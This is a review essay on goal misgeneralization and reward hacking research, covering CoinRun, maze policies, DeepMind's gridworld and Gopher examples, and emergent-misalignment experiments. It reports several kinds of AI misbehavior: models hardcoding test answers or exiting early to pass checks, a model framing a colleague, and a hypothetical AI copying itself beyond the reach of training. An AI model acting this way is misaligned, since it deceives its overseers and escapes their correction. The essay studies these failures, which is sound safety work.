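Alex Turner and colleagues examined one of Langosco's maze networks in a 2023 Forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. During training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 69.1 percent of the time.

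The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or the fork. Straight-line distance affected its choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the mouse could see the whole maze. A statistical model using such distances predicted the outcome 83.3 percent of the time. The paper version, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), reports 82.4 percent accuracy with three distances, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese.

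Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often drew the mouse toward the matching part of the maze, though it was hard to steer the mouse to some places.

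So the network had learned to seek cheese, but only in some situations. Turner and colleagues warn against describing it as a simple combination of a cheese goal and a corner goal, since the mouse sometimes went to neither place. "The agent learned the wrong goal" therefore describes this network poorly, though it is a fair summary of the CoinRun runs.

Brown and Young's results support a similar view of goals as a matter of degree. They tested their agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent about unfamiliar objects.

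### How much variety is enough?

The 2 percent result does not carry over to every task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three mouse-and-maze tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy called for different behavior. With ordinary training, the agent misgeneralized until this share reached about 10 percent in Cheese in the Corner and in their version of Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it, about 1 percent was enough.

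They also proved that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy when only a small share of levels separates the two goals. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the share of levels that separate the goals is α. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within ε of the best score, it can settle on the proxy whenever α ≤ ε.

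The length of training also matters. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained agents on a simplified Cheese in the Corner. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the result would have looked like goal misgeneralization.

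Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs performance against simplicity. It can prefer a worse but simpler policy as long as

δλ > (n / log n) δG

where δλ is the difference in complexity, δG the difference in average performance on the training levels, and n the number of episodes seen. When revealing levels are rare, δG is small and the learner needs more episodes to give up the simpler policy. If the coin is always at the end, δG is zero and further training on the same levels gives it no reason to switch. Elliott and colleagues have not shown that ordinary training follows this formula exactly, but the order of the stages fits it.

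Adding variety late in training may not erase what an agent learned earlier. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Varied levels may therefore help less if developers add them at the end of training than if they include them from the start, though Brown and Young did not test this with CoinRun.

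Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for the revealing levels automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training tries to minimize the agent's maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep choosing those levels. In the ideal case, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best return under any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

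In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were revealing, and some did so with far fewer. The best one worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels the researchers tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But it computed the best achievable return exactly, which is rarely possible outside a toy maze. When it instead estimated that return from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much return the agent was missing there.

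The approach also assumes that developers can train on the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to do without any reward from the new levels. Their system used observations of 50 levels with displaced coins to produce two candidate reward functions, and a person chose the right one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for a standard agent and 55.50 percent for a crude policy of always going right. Without the human answer, an agent pursuing both candidates reached 65.42 percent. The final agent did better than the others but still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, where Armstrong worked, so other researchers cannot easily check why it works or whether it would work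 elsewhere.

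## DeepMind's wider examples and the problem of classifying them

The game experiments all used reinforcement learning, but *Goal Misgeneralization* defines the failure for any learning system. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a better prompt or a little extra training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting, but its behavior without that tuning fits some other goal.

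The definition by Langosco and colleagues could also cover an agent that was incapable of doing what its designers wanted, which DeepMind's researchers would call a capability failure. The DeepMind researchers' extra requirement rules out such cases, but someone has to decide how much tuning still counts as quick.

The paper's simplest illustration uses no neural network. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice and learns from her past choices how to weigh cost, stops and night travel:

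score = θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × night

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night travel. She chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2, which give higher scores to expensive flights and night flights, produce 9, 1 and 3, so they also rank her choice first. They fit the only other choice in the training data too. Every flight Alice rejected had a stop, so a strong dislike of stops explains both choices. An assistant that learns the wrong weights will later book her the worst flight available. It meets the capability requirement because changing its weights would make it book the best one.

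### Three designed examples

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear. The researchers trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. When tested on 200-step episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

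The short episodes contained evidence of the right goal, since the agents ate some apples and never earned anything for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields still did well enough in 25 steps. The resulting fault was also partial, since the agents collected fewer apples than they should have but more than a pure shield collector would have.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops and never stops learning. With n trees standing, out of a maximum of 10, the chance that a new one appears is

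r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a new tree growing is about 0.29 with nine trees left and 0.087 with one, but only one in a million with none, so chopping the last tree almost stops regrowth. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared most of its environments of trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero, the forest never grew back.

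According to DeepMind, the agent was at first so bad at chopping that getting faster always helped, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". This is the least clear of the designed cases. The agent took a long time to learn restraint, so it is debatable whether it was already capable of sustainable chopping, as the definition requires. The example does support the researchers' point on the Forum that continual learning may not correct a system whose mistake ends the learning. They imagined an AI that copies itself to a server where training can no longer change it.

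The third example involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which the model asks the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?", despite an instruction in the prompt to give the value once all the variables were known. Its behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The researchers had not changed the network's weights, so the failure came entirely from the ten examples in the prompt.

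### Two cases nobody designed

An earlier DeepMind project had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in a particular order, in a 3D world with obstacles. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers later replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its own rewards and could have tried another order. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, but it lost far fewer points than when it competently followed the anti-expert.

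The case is good evidence that ordinary training can produce the fault, because nobody built the agent to fail like this. It is weaker evidence that the agent would run into trouble in normal use, because someone had to build the anti-expert.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, is the paper's only "possible" example. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it answered harmful questions in detail. The DeepMind researchers guessed that its training had mostly used innocent questions, whose informative answers were also harmless. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have approved of the harmful answers too.

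On the Forum, the researchers said the classification depends on whether the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal to the harmful answer. If so, InstructGPT's goal misgeneralized; if not, the model was gaming a flawed specification. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings would have been noisy, with some labelers favoring each response, so the researchers left the case open.

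Professional alignment researchers also classify such cases inconsistently. One Forum author described an AI to more than ten of them. During training, people judged its code changes correctly. After deployment, it forces people to approve useless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The author then added that the AI had written good code in training only to win trust, and almost everyone called it inner misalignment. The added detail was compatible with the original story, so that story should at most have counted as ambiguous.

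*Outer vs inner misalignment*, another Forum post, proposes asking whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases were the main cause. This avoids guessing at rewards that were never given, but it doesn't settle how to classify InstructGPT's failure, since noisy ratings and a shortage of harmful questions could both have contributed. Developers can address both without classifying the failure, by giving labelers clearer instructions and adding more harmful questions. The classification matters more to someone counting how often each kind of failure occurs.

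### How much coaxing the examples took

A Forum reader asked how hard the examples had been to find. Shah answered from memory that the sphere-following agent and InstructGPT had needed no adjustment and that the Gopher idea had worked immediately. Monster Gridworld had needed a lot of adjustment. The team knew from the start which failure it wanted, but the agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Tree Gridworld began as a version of the same game for continual learning. The team could not find an algorithm that could learn the game, and eventually removed the shields.

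Shah added that the team had tried many other ideas that never became good enough to publish. For example, they thought a language model that had summarized news articles might learn to state real-world facts, and then make some up when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its behavior looked generally weird, not as if it was competently pursuing a wrong goal.

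The published examples are thus the successful attempts from a search in which nobody counted the unsuccessful ones. This doesn't weaken them as demonstrations, because researchers who make monsters faster are not instructing an agent to hoard shields. But like Krakovna's list, the examples don't show how often the problem occurs. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that its designed examples provide little information about how likely the failure is in practice. It suggests varying features that stayed fixed in training and measuring how often this leads to goal misgeneralization.

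Some older image classifiers give slightly better evidence on this point, because their makers wanted them to work. One system for diagnosing skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another, for detecting pneumonia, relied partly on which hospital the X-ray came from. The DeepMind researchers count these as goal misgeneralization, although "detect rulers" is a goal only in a loose sense.

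The reader suggested that competent misgeneralization was not the default in most situations. Shah agreed about the systems of the time but did not expect this to hold for later systems, which would be more general and more competent.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects that the term covers two problems with different solutions. It describes two hypothetical AIs that make people happy during training by telling jokes and buying flowers. One cares about something like happiness, but its concept is wrong in extreme cases, so once it is powerful it locks people in cells and drugs them. The other never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other desires, including desires for energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behavior until it gained more options.

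Designers would have to get the faulty concept right even in extreme cases, whereas they would have to make the AI with mixed desires care about one particular thing at all. The post calls "misgeneralization" misleading for both AIs, and worse for the one with mixed desires, and compares them to human evolution. Natural selection favored reproduction, but people who use condoms have not misapplied a concept of genetic fitness, because their ancestors had no such concept. The post also warns that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of intelligence that smarter systems will outgrow, when a smarter AI may understand what people mean by happiness and still not pursue it.

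One of the CoinRun paper's authors replied that the AI with the faulty concept is a case of misspecification. If designers reward an agent for making people happy and it does so by drugging them, it does well on the training objective. Only the AI with mixed desires would have misgeneralized.

The reply is right if the reward would score drugged people as happy. If the reward came from human judges, they might have been horrified, and the case would then depend on the same unanswered question as the InstructGPT example. The co-author conceded that the CoinRun paper's definition has flaws, including its reliance on extending a reward function beyond the situations used in training. DeepMind's definition leaves out a system's internals by design, which makes it usable with today's systems. But it therefore can't distinguish a faulty concept from mixed desires, and someone choosing a remedy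 may need to know which one the system has.

Another reader complained that "misgeneralization" implies there is one natural, correct way to generalize. They suggested "malgeneralization", but admitted that people could take it to mean malicious generalization. The defense of the original term was that programmers routinely say their software did the wrong thing when they mean it didn't do what they had planned.

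### Correct answers learned for the wrong reasons

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* bears on this dispute because it questions whether training gives an agent a goal at all. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. He argues that reward does not normally produce such agents, because it strengthens whatever computations led to it. His argument covers only policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. On this view, an agent with the wrong goal may never have had the right one to misapply, which supports the complaint about the word.

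*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), which grew out of a suggestion by Turner, reports a failure that fits neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralization. The experiment used coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. With a prompt encouraging it to pass at any cost, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28 percent of the time. The experimenters then trained the model on only the honest solutions, with the encouraging prompt removed. After this training, it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the prompt in place during training, cheating fell.

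The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. The post says this is not goal misgeneralization, because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. It isn't ordinary specification gaming either, since the experimenters had approved only honest solutions.

Turner counted the result as a success for the 2022 view. A commenter objected that researchers had long worried about systems that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another answered that those worries concerned wrong goals that help to earn reward, whereas here thinking about cheating had not helped to earn it. The experiment tests Turner's claim only indirectly, because the model learned by imitating selected texts rather than by earning rewards. The effect also depended on the starting model,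 since the same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated often.

### Wrong goals in language models

The terms have blurred since language models became the main subject. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. Even the closest language-model counterpart of CoinRun is titled *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026). The researchers trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options in 135 new problems.

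| Model | Training | Correct | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled options | about 67% | about 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer always A | about 26% | about 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Shuffled options | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Answer always A | 31% | 94% |

Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. An AI judge found this in 66 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, although a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it in only 19 percent. These answers are unusually direct evidence of the capability that DeepMind's definition requires, because the model solved the problem before choosing the wrong answer. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut under the same reward.

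The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from answering A 27 percent of the time to 77 percent. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, the models from two of the three training runs still answered A about 84 percent of the time on those questions.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to fail in a chosen way. They taught it to answer either as "Alice", who solved questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, or as "Bob", who did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40 percent to zero. Refusing hardly counts as pursuing a goal, but the result was similar when the unhelpful persona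 instead gave the letter after the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer.

Their mathematics also shows why a correct reward may fail to choose between goals. Suppose a model follows policy i with probability w_i, and that policy earns an average reward r_i in training. If training adjusts only these probabilities, through a score η_i for each policy, then

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄)

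where r̄ is the model's average reward. Policies that earn less than the best eventually die out. If two policies tie for the best, the more common one gains on the other for as long as worse policies remain, even though the reward does not favor it. In a further experiment with questions labeled by year, training on 2025 left the model underperforming on 2026 and 2027, and training on 2026 did not fix 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues say their constructions may not resemble natural failures, so this shows that retraining on new tasks can fail without showing that it usually does.

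Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on failures nobody planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, they searched commercial models for ordinary behaviors that appear in the wrong place. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Their search program repeatedly rewrote its prompts to provoke a given fault, ending with 75 prompts for each model and fault. Of the prompts meant to provoke an unwarranted contradiction, 52 percent succeeded with Haiku 4.5, 23 percent with GPT-5.1 and 9 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to provoke such replies, ordinary users would see far fewer of them. Still, rewording the prompts reduced the faults only slightly.

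Murray and colleagues traced similar faults in Tülu 3, an open model, to accidental patterns in its training data. This is the mechanism behind goal misgeneralization, but many of the results look more like misplaced habits than goals.

### When reward hacking spreads

A flawed reward can also change a model's behavior in situations where the reward was not used. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on its coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Other groups have since tried to reproduce this with open models, and their results vary widely.

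In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave four models coding tasks that allowed three kinds of cheating. In one setup, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. They then ran unrelated tests, including one in which a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation.

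After training on the documents and then on the coding tasks, one version of Olmo-7B framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials. It averaged only 12.8 percent across the misalignment tests, and a comparison model that had no chance to cheat also became more misaligned. The two Olmo-32B runs averaged 6.3 and 5.7 percent. Both GPT-OSS models failed to learn the hacks from documents alone. The researchers concluded that cheating was consistent but its wider effects varied.

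In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by hardcoding the expected answers or by exiting before the tests ran. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. When the training prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case, the models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so their effect may depend on the model or the training setup.

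The models earned reward for the same hacks with and without the prompt, so the flawed reward alone cannot explain why only some became broadly misaligned. How the models generalized from cheating must matter too. The wider behavior is specification gaming followed by a failure of generalization, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of goal misgeneralization because the training feedback was wrong.

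Jose and Stastny also tried giving the reassuring message in advance, in about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The models came to describe hacking favorably, but after learning to cheat they were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with documents would get the four highest scores by chance once in 126 times, which is the reported p-value of 0.008. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break.

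Later in 2026, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov, fellows in the research program MATS, found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of these tasks without giving them documents about the hacks. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks. But they scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The results were similar when the researchers forbade cheating in the strongest terms during training, hoping that the models' disobedience would spread to other behavior. Both models do become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the varied tasks may have taught the models a collection of tricks instead of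 a general character, or that documents about hacking help to cause the broader misalignment, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.
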